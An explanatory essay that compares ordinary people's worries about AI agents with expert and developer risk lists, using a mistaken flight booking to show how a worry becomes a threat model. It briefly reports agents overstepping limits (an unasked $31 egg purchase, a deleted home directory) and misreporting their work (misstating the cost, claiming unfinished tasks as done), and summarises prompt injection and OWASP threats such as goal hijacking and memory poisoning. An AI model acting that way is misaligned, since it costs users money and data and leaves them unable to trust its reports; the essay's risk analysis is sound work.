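# What ordinary people's worries about AI agents reveal about neglected risks

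## AI agents, threat models and what it means to neglect a risk

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, acting on files, accounts or other people. Companies now sell agents that shop, book travel, write and run code, and answer customers. As these products have spread, people who do not work on AI have begun to describe what could go wrong, in internet forums, surveys, focus groups and public assemblies. Researchers, companies and standards bodies keep risk taxonomies, or organised lists of risk categories. The question is whether these lay worries include any dangers that the specialists have overlooked.

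Ordinary people may notice risks that experts neglect, because they use agents in settings that no designer planned for and feel losses too small to make the news. But they see only part of the system. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States and found that they readily recognised failures visible in an AI system's output, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that begin earlier, such as in the way a developer collects data. So if nobody outside the field mentions a danger, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

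### One trip, booked two ways

If someone asks a chatbot to help plan a week in Lisbon in May, it lists flights and hotels. The traveller then picks a flight, opens the airline's site, checks the dates and types in a card number, with several chances to notice a bad suggestion. An agent takes over those later steps. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) also uses travel booking to show the difference. Its example agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly.

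The agent first reads a calendar, and perhaps some old emails, to work out when the traveller is free. For this it relies on standing access, a permission that the user gives once and that lasts until the user withdraws it. Joshi notes that an agent connected to someone's email, calendar and messages could also infer medical conditions or financial activity. The access also outlasts the task. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a browser that saves cookies after the user signs in to a site, so that it can return later, and that keeps working after the user has shut down the computer. The model never sees the password, and the user can clear the cookies at any time but has to remember to do so.

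Next the agent chooses a week, since "a week in May" leaves it four or five to pick from. Handling instructions this loose is part of what makes a system an agent. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with under-specified requests.

The agent then spends money. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a wallet for this, introduced in November 2026 and initially available to some subscribers in the United States. The user saves a card once, then reviews the merchant, items, total and card before each payment and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. Agents have not always waited for approval. Joshi recounts how an earlier OpenAI agent, asked only to find the nearby shop with the cheapest eggs, bought a dozen for $31 and misreported the cost.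 In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

The agent also affects bystanders, people who never agreed to deal with someone else's agent. They include the hotel clerk who answers its message about a late arrival and the friend on the same booking whose passport number the traveller has passed on. The clerk may not know that a machine wrote the message. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents in their index.

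The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes the change as a move from using tools to delegating outcomes. People have long delegated to each other, and Downs, in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, reports on interviews with carers, advisers, charity workers and others who act for people. One recurring pattern was that good helpers keep planning separate from doing. With a chatbot, the two are already separate because the traveller carries out every step, but with an agent someone has to build that separation in.

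### From a worry to a threat model

A common concern about AI agents is who pays if one books the wrong thing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions of the world about agents. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important, and around eight in ten preferred a system that asks before it acts in high-stakes settings, even if that makes it slower.

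Still, nobody can look up a question in a risk taxonomy, so it helps to turn the question into a threat model, which is easier to compare with the taxonomy's entries. A threat model describes a route to harm in four parts: what is at risk, who or what threatens it, the steps that lead to the harm, and who bears the loss. The traveller's question already includes some of these.

| Field | In the question | What an analyst must add |
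|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Money ("pays") | The price of a nonrefundable ticket, and of a second one for the right dates |
| From whom or what | "It" | The traveller's own agent, with no thief and no dishonest seller involved |
| By which steps | "Books the wrong thing" | A loose instruction; the agent picks the wrong week; the traveller approves without checking, or the agent does not ask; the airline issues a valid ticket |
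| Who bears the loss | "Who" (left open) | Probably the traveller, unless a contract or a law moves the loss elsewhere |

*RAILS* (2026), a technical proposal for settling purchases made by agents, describes almost exactly this case, in which an AI travel agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The agent had authority to buy, the payment was valid, and an honest merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The user is still worse off, and according to *RAILS* no existing payment or authorisation system is built to catch the mistake.

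The last field is therefore the hard one to fill in. OpenAI says that a card in its wallet keeps its protections for "qualifying disputes", but a dispute over a ticket that the traveller approved and the airline honoured seems unlikely to succeed. Joshi writes that most developers of agents supply them "as-is" and disclaim responsibility in their terms of use. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a firm is answerable for its AI agent just as it is for an employee. This helps a customer whom the airline's agent has misled, but it is much less clear that it helps a traveller whose own agent misread the calendar. The approval screen gives the traveller a chance to catch the error, but it also gives everyone else a reason to say that the traveller chose the ticket.

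Most of the table's right-hand column did not come from the person who asked. Some help with the translation is legitimate, because members of the public may lack the vocabulary to report a harm, a point Li and colleagues take from earlier work on harm taxonomies. But a generous analyst could turn almost any unease into a respectable threat model, so it is worth keeping the two columns apart. The threat models in the table are also not estimates of risk, because they give neither the probability of an event nor the size of its consequences. Li and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the two, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

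### Three forms of neglect

Specialists can neglect a risk by leaving it off their lists (missing), listing it but rating it low (low-ranked), or naming it without anyone testing for it or being responsible for it (unmeasured).

Grief at the loss of an AI companion is an example of a risk missing from expert taxonomies, though it concerns chatbots and not agents. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to categorize 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms. About 8,500 posts expressed this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing frameworks, divided AI risks into 24 subdomains and found that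 the average framework covered only 8 of them. It is therefore normal for a single framework to omit a risk, and an omission is notable only when all the main frameworks share it.

Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use is an example of a low-ranked risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise. Overreliance came twentieth of 24 risks by rated severity, but eighth when the 272 experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what the experts cared about, or that risks outside a person's own expertise are more salient, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. The top of the scale stood for outcomes such as more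 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Damage made up of many small events gets near that level only if someone adds the events together. The low rank may still be correct, and public concern about a low-ranked risk does not show that the experts rated it wrongly.

Prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or an email hijacks the agent that reads it, is an example of a neglected risk that is known but unmeasured. Experts know the risk well, and in 2025 security researchers found several such vulnerabilities in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Perplexity has published research on defences, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Comet itself. Of the 30 agents in their index, 25 had no published results from internal safety testing. They worked from public documents up to the end of 2025, so some developers may have run tests and kept the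 results private, but users and regulators cannot tell whether an agent was tested privately or not at all.

A risk can also be neglected because no one takes responsibility for it. The experts in the Delphi study judged users and the affected public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for addressing those risks. The "as-is" terms Joshi describes disclaim part of that responsibility.

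### When a worry reveals a neglected risk

A lay worry counts as revealing a neglected threat model if it meets three conditions: someone can state it as a route to harm, the expert lists neglect that route in one of the three ways above, and incidents or sound reasoning support it. Many sincere worries don't meet all three. Reasoning alone must sometimes be enough, because a new product has no record of incidents.

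One Reddit user quoted by Rowe and colleagues complained that a smart-home device had "got a lot creepier". This complaint only expresses a feeling, but the Reddit user also wrote that the device comments on emotions in the user's voice. A threat model could start from that detail, though it would need to state who receives the inferences about emotion and how the recipient could use them against the user.

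Another user came back to the computer to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. The post describes a real incident with a clear route to harm, but it confirms a risk that specialists already know about. More than three-quarters of the frameworks in *The AI risk repository* cover the safety of AI systems. Rowe and colleagues draw a narrower point from posts like this one. Users often cannot tell what an agent has done, because some agents report success on work they never finished. This problem has a better claim to be neglected. Rowe and colleagues argue that most taxonomies treat agent harms as extensions of older privacy and security problems.

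Suppose somebody fears an agent will memorise their card number and leak it. It is clear how the harm would happen. The fear is mostly a misunderstanding for purchases through OpenAI's wallet, which gives the agent a substitute credential and hides the real card details, but it makes sense if the user has typed the number into the agent.

The question about who pays does well on two of the conditions. It can be turned into a threat model, and the reasoning in *RAILS* and at least one incident support it, though that incident involved only $31. Whether the experts neglect it depends on what their lists contain.

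### Four kinds of evidence

Forum analysis means collecting posts that people wrote for their own reasons and sorting them by theme, by hand or with a language model. Since no researcher chose the topic, the posts can describe harms that nobody thought to ask about, sometimes within days of the event. But the people who post are unrepresentative of the public. Reddit's users, for example, are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected describe harm to the author, so they provide less information about harm to bystanders. The sorting also produces errors. In a check of 100 posts, 70% of those that the model had flagged as describing AI harm did describe it. Forum analysis can show that a harm happens to somebody and how that person describes it, but not how many people share the experience.

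In a focus group, a moderator takes a few people, often six to ten, through open questions for an hour or two. Researchers usually recruit people who have something in common, such as parents of teenagers or users of one product, rather than a representative sample of the population. As participants respond to each other's stories and objections, researchers hear their reasoning, such as why someone would give an agent access to their calendar but not their bank account. The groups are too small to support percentages, and a confident speaker can sway the others.

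A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, starts with a survey of a representative sample. The participants then read briefing materials, talk in small groups, put questions to experts and answer the same survey again. Unlike an ordinary survey, the second round records what people think after they have given the subject some attention. This helps separate neglected risks from misunderstandings, because a worry that fades after the briefing may have rested on a mistake, and one that remains deserves a closer look. The drawback is that the organisers write both the briefing and the survey. If they have overlooked a danger, participants may raise it in the small groups, but the survey won't measure their concern about it. A briefing that shares the experts' blind spots could even lead participants to drop a sound worry.

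Citizens' assemblies last longer and end in recommendations. The organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. A few dozen to more than a hundred members hear evidence over several days or weekends, deliberate and vote on what to recommend. A citizens' jury does the same with perhaps one or two dozen people. Assemblies are good evidence of what informed people want done and what they would give up for it. They are less direct evidence of worries, which readers often have to infer from the recommendations. For example, a recommendation that every automated decision should have a named human contact suggests a fear of having nobody to complain to, but other fears would fit it as well. The body that commissions the assembly also sets its question, so members who are asked how a health service should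 use AI may never discuss agents that book their holidays.

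## What experts and developers list as risks

The traveller's question about who pays is neglected only if experts omit it from their lists of risks, rank it low or leave it untested. Researchers have sorted risks from published documents into categories, rated those categories, and answered an open question about their worries. Developers have written warnings about their models and ranked the risks of their own products, and security specialists have listed the main threats to agents. Only the developers' rankings and the security list are specifically about agents, while the rest cover AI in general.

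### How the 24 categories came about

The most widely used set of categories comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024 with *The AI risk repository*. They gathered 43 frameworks that classify AI risks and extracted the risks from each. They then sorted these risks into an existing taxonomy, changing its categories where the risks didn't fit. The database has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

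A category exists in this system only if earlier specialists wrote about the risk. Adding more frameworks corrects for the blind spots of any one author, but not for those they all share. Slattery and colleagues also assigned each risk to the one subdomain that suited it best, so a passage about an opaque system that nobody answers for would probably count only towards opacity, and the totals would leave out the lack of accountability.

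The Repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so on purpose, and whether they did so before or after deployment. This roughly covers the "from whom or what" field of a threat model. Neither classification has a field for who bears the loss.

Few of the original 43 documents mentioned the welfare of AI systems, competitive races between developers, or the loss of a shared sense of reality. But a risk can worry experts even when few documents mention it. When Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel about the 24 subdomains, competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score, and loss of consensus reality was among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern.

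### The Delphi panel and its ratings

The panel's 272 members came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Among those who gave a region, 43% were in North America and 36% in Europe, with only two people in Africa and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. About 68% were men. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations, while nine people worked at frontier AI companies. The study is therefore mostly evidence of what researchers in rich countries think, and much weaker evidence of developers' views. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

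The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

For each risk they knew well, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how bad they expected the next five years to be. The severity score is the average level, weighted by those points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart from the research group behind the study, gives a worked example. If an expert assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic, the score is

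(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual and the share of experts who put each among their top three concerns.

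| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
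| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside the top five |

The order within this table means little because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe are also uncertain. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and it reflects only how much the experts disagreed, not how accurate they were. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Still, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigations.

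### Why overreliance came eighth and twentieth

Overreliance is the category closest to many of the public's worries about depending on AI. It ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity. Its definition covers emotional and material dependence, misplaced trust in AI during a critical situation such as a medical emergency, and weaker social ties.

Part of the gap arises because different groups of experts answered the two questions. All 272 experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. If people find risks outside their own field more salient, as Saeri and colleagues suggest, the 111 should have chosen overreliance less often than the other 161. Anyone can check this in the public data.

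Their other suggestion, that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about, looks stronger. The scale describes ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. It leaves out psychological harm, lost skill and dependence. An expert who feared that people would stop being able to make decisions for themselves had to rate that risk in terms of deaths, dollars or violated rights. The panel had a similar problem with AI welfare, since none of the ten kinds of harm could happen to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to treat the low score as a judgment on the risk.

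An expert who was certain that overreliance would cause substantial harm, and nothing worse, would give it a score of 3, well below everything in the table. An expert who thought negligible and catastrophic harm equally likely would also give a score of 3. Someone asked to name a top concern may care a great deal about the difference between these two cases, and may reasonably choose the harm that is certain to happen.

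The levels are also far apart. Financial loss counts as substantial from $1 million, severe from $100 million and catastrophic from $100 billion, so each step up adds one point to the score but multiplies the loss by a hundred or more. By this standard, the agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31 did negligible harm. A million such purchases would do substantial harm, and more than three billion would do catastrophic harm. The experts had to add up such losses themselves, and one complained that it was unclear whether to judge the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

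Overreliance is also a separate category from "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who hand key decisions to AI and lose the ability to shape their own lives. An expert worried about dependence in general could have voted for either. Overreliance's twentieth place is therefore weak evidence that dependence on AI does little damage, though it is fair evidence that few of the experts who rated overreliance expected it to kill a million people by 2030.

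### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The Delphi study based its finding that the most vulnerable are not the most responsible on ratings of seven kinds of actor. AI users and "affected stakeholders", who include bystanders to someone else's agent, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. On most risks, affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scored 4 or 5.

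A gap like this is normal in other industries. Airline passengers, for example, are vulnerable to crashes but aren't responsible for inspecting the engines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, explains that aviation and medicine address the gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or absent. Without them, people who suffer harm have little recourse, and the companies best able to prevent it have little reason to spend money on prevention.

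This is close to the traveller's question of who will refund the ticket. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. That definition is mostly about who should prevent the wrong booking, and that can be a different party. A developer might be best placed to stop an agent misreading calendars, while an insurer or the airline pays when it happens.

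The experts disagreed about responsibility, and further rounds could not settle the dispute because much of it was about values. One argued that users should sometimes carry more responsibility than developers, because a knife maker held responsible for every stabbing will end up making blunt knives. Another, writing about privacy from experience at a company that deploys AI, put the main responsibility on deployers, because they choose the suppliers, decide what to log and make the promises to users. A third thought users bore very little responsibility, since they have learned to skip the terms and conditions and often can't use a service without accepting them.

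That last comment is about consent, so at least one expert had the concern even though no category is named for it. Another expert asked to add a type of actor, the recipient of an AI-enabled service, such as a person refused a loan because of the bank's biased system. The existing "affected stakeholder" type arguably covers that person already, but it groups them with everyone else whom AI affects indirectly.

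Saeri and colleagues discuss the danger of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is shared among many actors and ends up belonging to none of them. They raise it when interpreting their results, but it was not one of the 24 risks that the panel rated, so the study has no score for it.

### What AI researchers say unprompted

The Delphi experts could choose only from categories that other specialists had already written. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Their survey is the fairest match for research that asks the public open questions, because respondents choose the subject in both. Karanam, the survey's primary coder, sorted the answers by hand after the team had tried automated methods, and acknowledges that hand-sorting left room for subjective judgment.

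No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6% of responses, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%. In the Delphi ranking, by contrast, dangerous capabilities tied for first place. The two panels were different and were asked different questions. People will think of a disaster when asked for the worst plausible outcome, but may think of recent news when asked what worries them.

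Responsibility accounted for 3.0% of responses, slightly less than existential risk. This category covers developers or users who avoid responsibility or shift it to others, and Karanam's example is about irresponsible deployment, which is careless conduct before the harm. Even fewer researchers may therefore have had redress in mind. More researchers worried that the public misunderstands AI (5.4%).

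Worries about harms that build up slowly appeared under several codes, including overuse (3.3%), deskilling (2.3%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These figures can't be added together because one answer could receive more than one code. There was no code for consent. The closest was participation, which covered criticism of the lack of public involvement in decisions about AI and applied to 0.1% of responses, or about four people. Some concern about consent may also have been coded as privacy (4.0%) or training data (1.1%). One response under training data objected to developers taking creators' work.

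The question asked what worries people *most*, so a low percentage doesn't show that few people worry about a risk. Accountability would score zero even if every researcher considered it the second most important problem. The Delphi item was less affected by this because it allowed three choices.

The answers also suggest that experts don't always think in threat models, and that their fears can be as vague as the public's. Many researchers wrote about misuse, but few said who would misuse what, or how. One of Karanam's examples describes AI as a powerful tool that can be "misused in the wrong hands", which explains how harm would happen no more fully than the complaint about a creepy smart-home device does.

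### What developers write down and what they work on

Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it may fail. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It compared these mentions with the risks in the MIT Repository and with real events in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

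The developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, while the Repository's sources paid more attention to broad social effects. Both gave little space to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the recorded incidents. Specialists can evidently overlook a harm even when examples of it are already public. Incident records also have gaps because they depend on someone reporting the event, and a stolen deposit is more likely to be reported than a slow loss of skill.

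A model card is also an awkward place to look for worries about agents, because its writer usually doesn't know which accounts or tools someone will later connect to the model. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who make those connections when they build agent products for users. Before the interview, each developer chose the three most concerning principles from a list of eight, which included accountability, and marked which related risks were relevant to their product.

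Ten risks came up in the interviews. The most common was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised, since one mistake can spoil every later step of a task. Next were actions that nobody can explain or trace (16), leaks of personal information or intellectual property (14), and attacks on the tools and data an agent uses (10). Three risks tied for fifth, with 8 developers each: unclear accountability, agents breaking their own rules, and agents behaving differently each time. Accountability was on the list of principles, so some of the eight who raised it may not have thought of it without the prompt.

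The developers also ranked risks, but each ranked a different set of five, chosen at random from those they had marked as relevant. Lee and colleagues used the exercise to learn the reasons behind the rankings, so it doesn't show where accountability ranked overall. Developers ranked a risk higher if it could reduce the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), make users less willing to adopt the agent (13), or cause a serious failure after release (12). One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it came later in the product plan.

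When these developers talked about accountability, they often meant blame inside an organisation. One worked on a system that several teams had built, so it was hard to say whose part had failed. Another called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker would be to blame if it worked badly. A third thought nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake. Fifteen of the 35 developers described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their role. The developers rarely mentioned the customers affected by an agent's mistake, such as someone who receives the wrong ticket.

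The interviews also show why a developer might know about a risk and not address it. Asking the user to confirm each important action makes an agent safer, and seven developers had added such steps. But most of the available controls make the agent less independent, and the company is selling that independence. One developer had resorted to a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution".

All 35 developers interviewed worked for one company and had already dealt with agent risks, so other developers may well be less aware of these risks. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company. The study is better evidence of how commercial pressure shapes priorities than of how common any one worry is across the industry.

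### The security list for agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Several entries describe how an attacker can turn an agent against its user by hijacking its goals, poisoning its memory, getting it to misuse its tools or run unexpected code, or tampering with the outside components it relies on. The other entries cover the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, people's misplaced trust in an agent, and rogue agents that depart from their intended purpose.

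This is much closer to daily life with an agent than most of the Repository's 24 categories. Standing access, for instance, makes the abuse of privileges possible, since an attacker who takes over an agent also gains any permissions the user forgot to withdraw. But security specialists usually start with an attacker or a malfunction, and the Lisbon booking involves no attacker, only an ordinary misreading of a calendar. The entry on misplaced trust comes closest to describing the booking, because the traveller approved the wrong week without checking it.

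An earlier OWASP guide to agent threats, from February 2025, included "repudiation and untraceability", meaning actions that nobody can trace or account for. Good logs would help by showing that the agent chose the wrong dates and that the traveller tapped "approve", but they wouldn't settle who should pay.

### Where three lay worries could fit

The table gives the closest entry in each list to worries about accountability, consent and cumulative harm. Several of these matches are loose, and a match doesn't mean the list covers the worry well.

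| List | Accountability | Consent | Cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository categories, which Saeri and colleagues also used | Lack of transparency, whose definition mentions difficulty holding actors accountable; governance failure | Loss of privacy, which includes inferring private information without consent | Overreliance; loss of human agency; growing inequality |
| Model cards in the AI Model Risk Catalog | Statements about what a model is not suitable for | Notes on where the training data came from | Bias, when a model repeats it over many decisions |
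| Open survey, Karanam | Responsibility (3.0%); regulation (4.0%) | Participation (0.1%); privacy (4.0%); training data (1.1%) | Overuse (3.3%); deskilling (2.3%); disempowerment (1.0%) |
| Developer interviews, Lee and colleagues | Unclear accountability (8 of 35); untraceable actions (16 of 35) | Leaks of personal information (14 of 35) | Compounding errors (7 of 35), though only within one agent's workflow |
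| OWASP list for agents | Misplaced trust in an agent; untraceable actions in the earlier guide | Abuse of identity and privileges, when an agent exceeds what the user allowed | Cascading failures, which spread quickly from agent to agent; poisoned memory, which can last |

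## Surveys that compare the public with experts

Even a risk that appears on every expert list can matter far more to the public than to experts. Surveys that ask both groups about the same risks can measure that difference, and can also reveal dangers that experts know well and the public overlooks. Most of this research concerns chatbots or AI in general, and only one of the polls discussed here asks about agents by name.

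### What the public sees and misses

The best evidence on the limits of lay knowledge is a survey of 960 people in the United States by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants imagined using Waso, a fictional chatbot, so that their opinions of real products such as ChatGPT would affect their answers less. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of 12 "failure modes", which are recurring ways that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, cause harm. Many scenarios came from public databases of AI incidents. In one scenario, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes and gets one that includes a cereal containing nuts. In another, a lawyer copies Waso's output into a court filing without checking it.

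Eight experts judged whether the scenarios illustrated the failures the researchers intended. Four experts looked at each scenario, and at least three of the four agreed with the researchers on 21 of the 24. In one of the disputed scenarios, a student asks Waso about a current event, and Waso replies with long excerpts from a paywalled news article. The researchers had classed this as a poor answer, but the experts saw a problem with how the developer had collected its data, and the researchers changed the category. The term "expert" is used loosely here, since the eight were five PhD students, two master's students and an assistant professor. They could apply a list of definitions well, but their agreement doesn't show that the list is complete.

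In August 2025 each participant read one scenario. About half saw only the opening situation and wrote something that could go wrong. Their most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8%) and invented facts (26.7%). Very few mentioned malicious use, how developers collect data, or a developer's failure to explain what its product can't do. More than half of all participants said only good things when asked about AI's abilities in general, and one called AI "non biased and fact based".

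A scenario in which a user asks Waso for long-weekend ideas shows how a worry about consent can stay hidden. Of the 20 or so people who read only this request, 18 mentioned wasted time, and no other harm came up in even a fifth of the answers. A separate group of about 20 also read Waso's reply, which suggested a trip because the user hadn't been on one for months. This was true, but the user had not recently told Waso this. Seven people in this group raised the lack of notice or control over how Waso uses personal data. An agent with standing access to a calendar could draw the same conclusion without mentioning it, and its user would have no more reason to object than the first group did.

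Still, these answers show what came to people's minds, not everything they knew. The question asked for "something" that could go wrong, so a person who thought first of poisoning a friend had little reason to add a point about training data. Participants who read about a failure and rated how likely it was found misuse by other people especially plausible, although hardly anyone had volunteered it. Everyone who read about students using Waso for essays they were supposed to write themselves thought this very likely. Li and colleagues add that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from imagining a user who causes harm.

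The blind spot may also be partly due to the sample, which had more experience with chatbots than the public as a whole. Some 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a survey that Li and colleagues cite. People who use a chatbot every day learn to spot its bad answers, but they can't see from the chat where its training data came from. The 63 participants who used no AI tools brought up data collection more often, and one of them said that the technology "is built on the theft of intellectual properties".

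The setting also changed which harms people named. Asked in general terms about AI's impact, they mainly named lost jobs (12.8%), damage to the environment (11.6%) and the loss of creativity and critical thinking (10.4%). When given specific scenarios, they also named injuries, lawsuits and lost money. Two scenarios involved the same failure, a lapse of common sense, but people associated the nut recipe with bodily injury and the faulty list of African countries with wasted time and false beliefs. A survey about chatbots is therefore a poor guide to what people would say about agents, and this one did not ask anyone to imagine Waso spending money.

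Participants also said, in their own words, who should address the potential harms. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%, often because "They built it". Only 11.6% mentioned users and 7.1% the general public, while 29.5% wanted several parties to share the work. The experts on the Delphi panel held a broadly similar view, giving developers and governments most of the responsibility.

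The public and experts might agree less about who should pay when an agent makes a mistake, but neither study asked about this. One participant thought it was "really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has". On that view, a traveller who approved a ticket for the wrong week has nobody else to blame. Li and colleagues object that this may expect too much of ordinary users, since developers publish little that would help them understand those limitations.

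### How each group weighs risk against benefit

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany, to the same statements. *AI & Society* published a later version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in 2026. The academics' expertise varied considerably, and 62 of them described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge.

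Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They judged how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35), more useful (15 against −5) and less bad overall (−4 against −20).

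To estimate how much weight each group gives to risk and to benefit, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation that predicts the overall judgment from the other two. On the 200-point scale, the equations are:

Experts: overall value = −10.1 − (0.195 × risk) + (0.623 × benefit)

Public: overall value = −3.6 − (0.361 × risk) + (0.703 × benefit)

Among experts who see the same benefit in AI, the equation predicts an overall judgment about 2 points lower for every 10 additional points of risk they see. Among the public, the difference is 3.6 points. A point of benefit affects that judgment about 3.2 times as much as a point of risk among experts, and just under twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily.

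But this difference in weights explains almost none of the public's gloomier view. If the public's average ratings go into the *experts'* equation, the result is

−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) = −20.1,

which is practically the same as the public's real average of −19.7. The public is gloomier because it sees more risk and less benefit in the first place. The weights are also sensitive to the method. When Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis with each statement, instead of each person, as the unit, the weight on risk was nearly the same for both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public).

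The ratings of single statements are more useful for finding neglected risks.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes society lazy | −4 | 27 | 10 | 38 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 57 | 34 | 50 | 53 |
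| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

Experts were, however, more worried than the public about AI that favours some groups of people or knows everything about a person. Bias and data collection are hard to notice in any one output, so this finding fits the pattern that Li and colleagues found in the United States.

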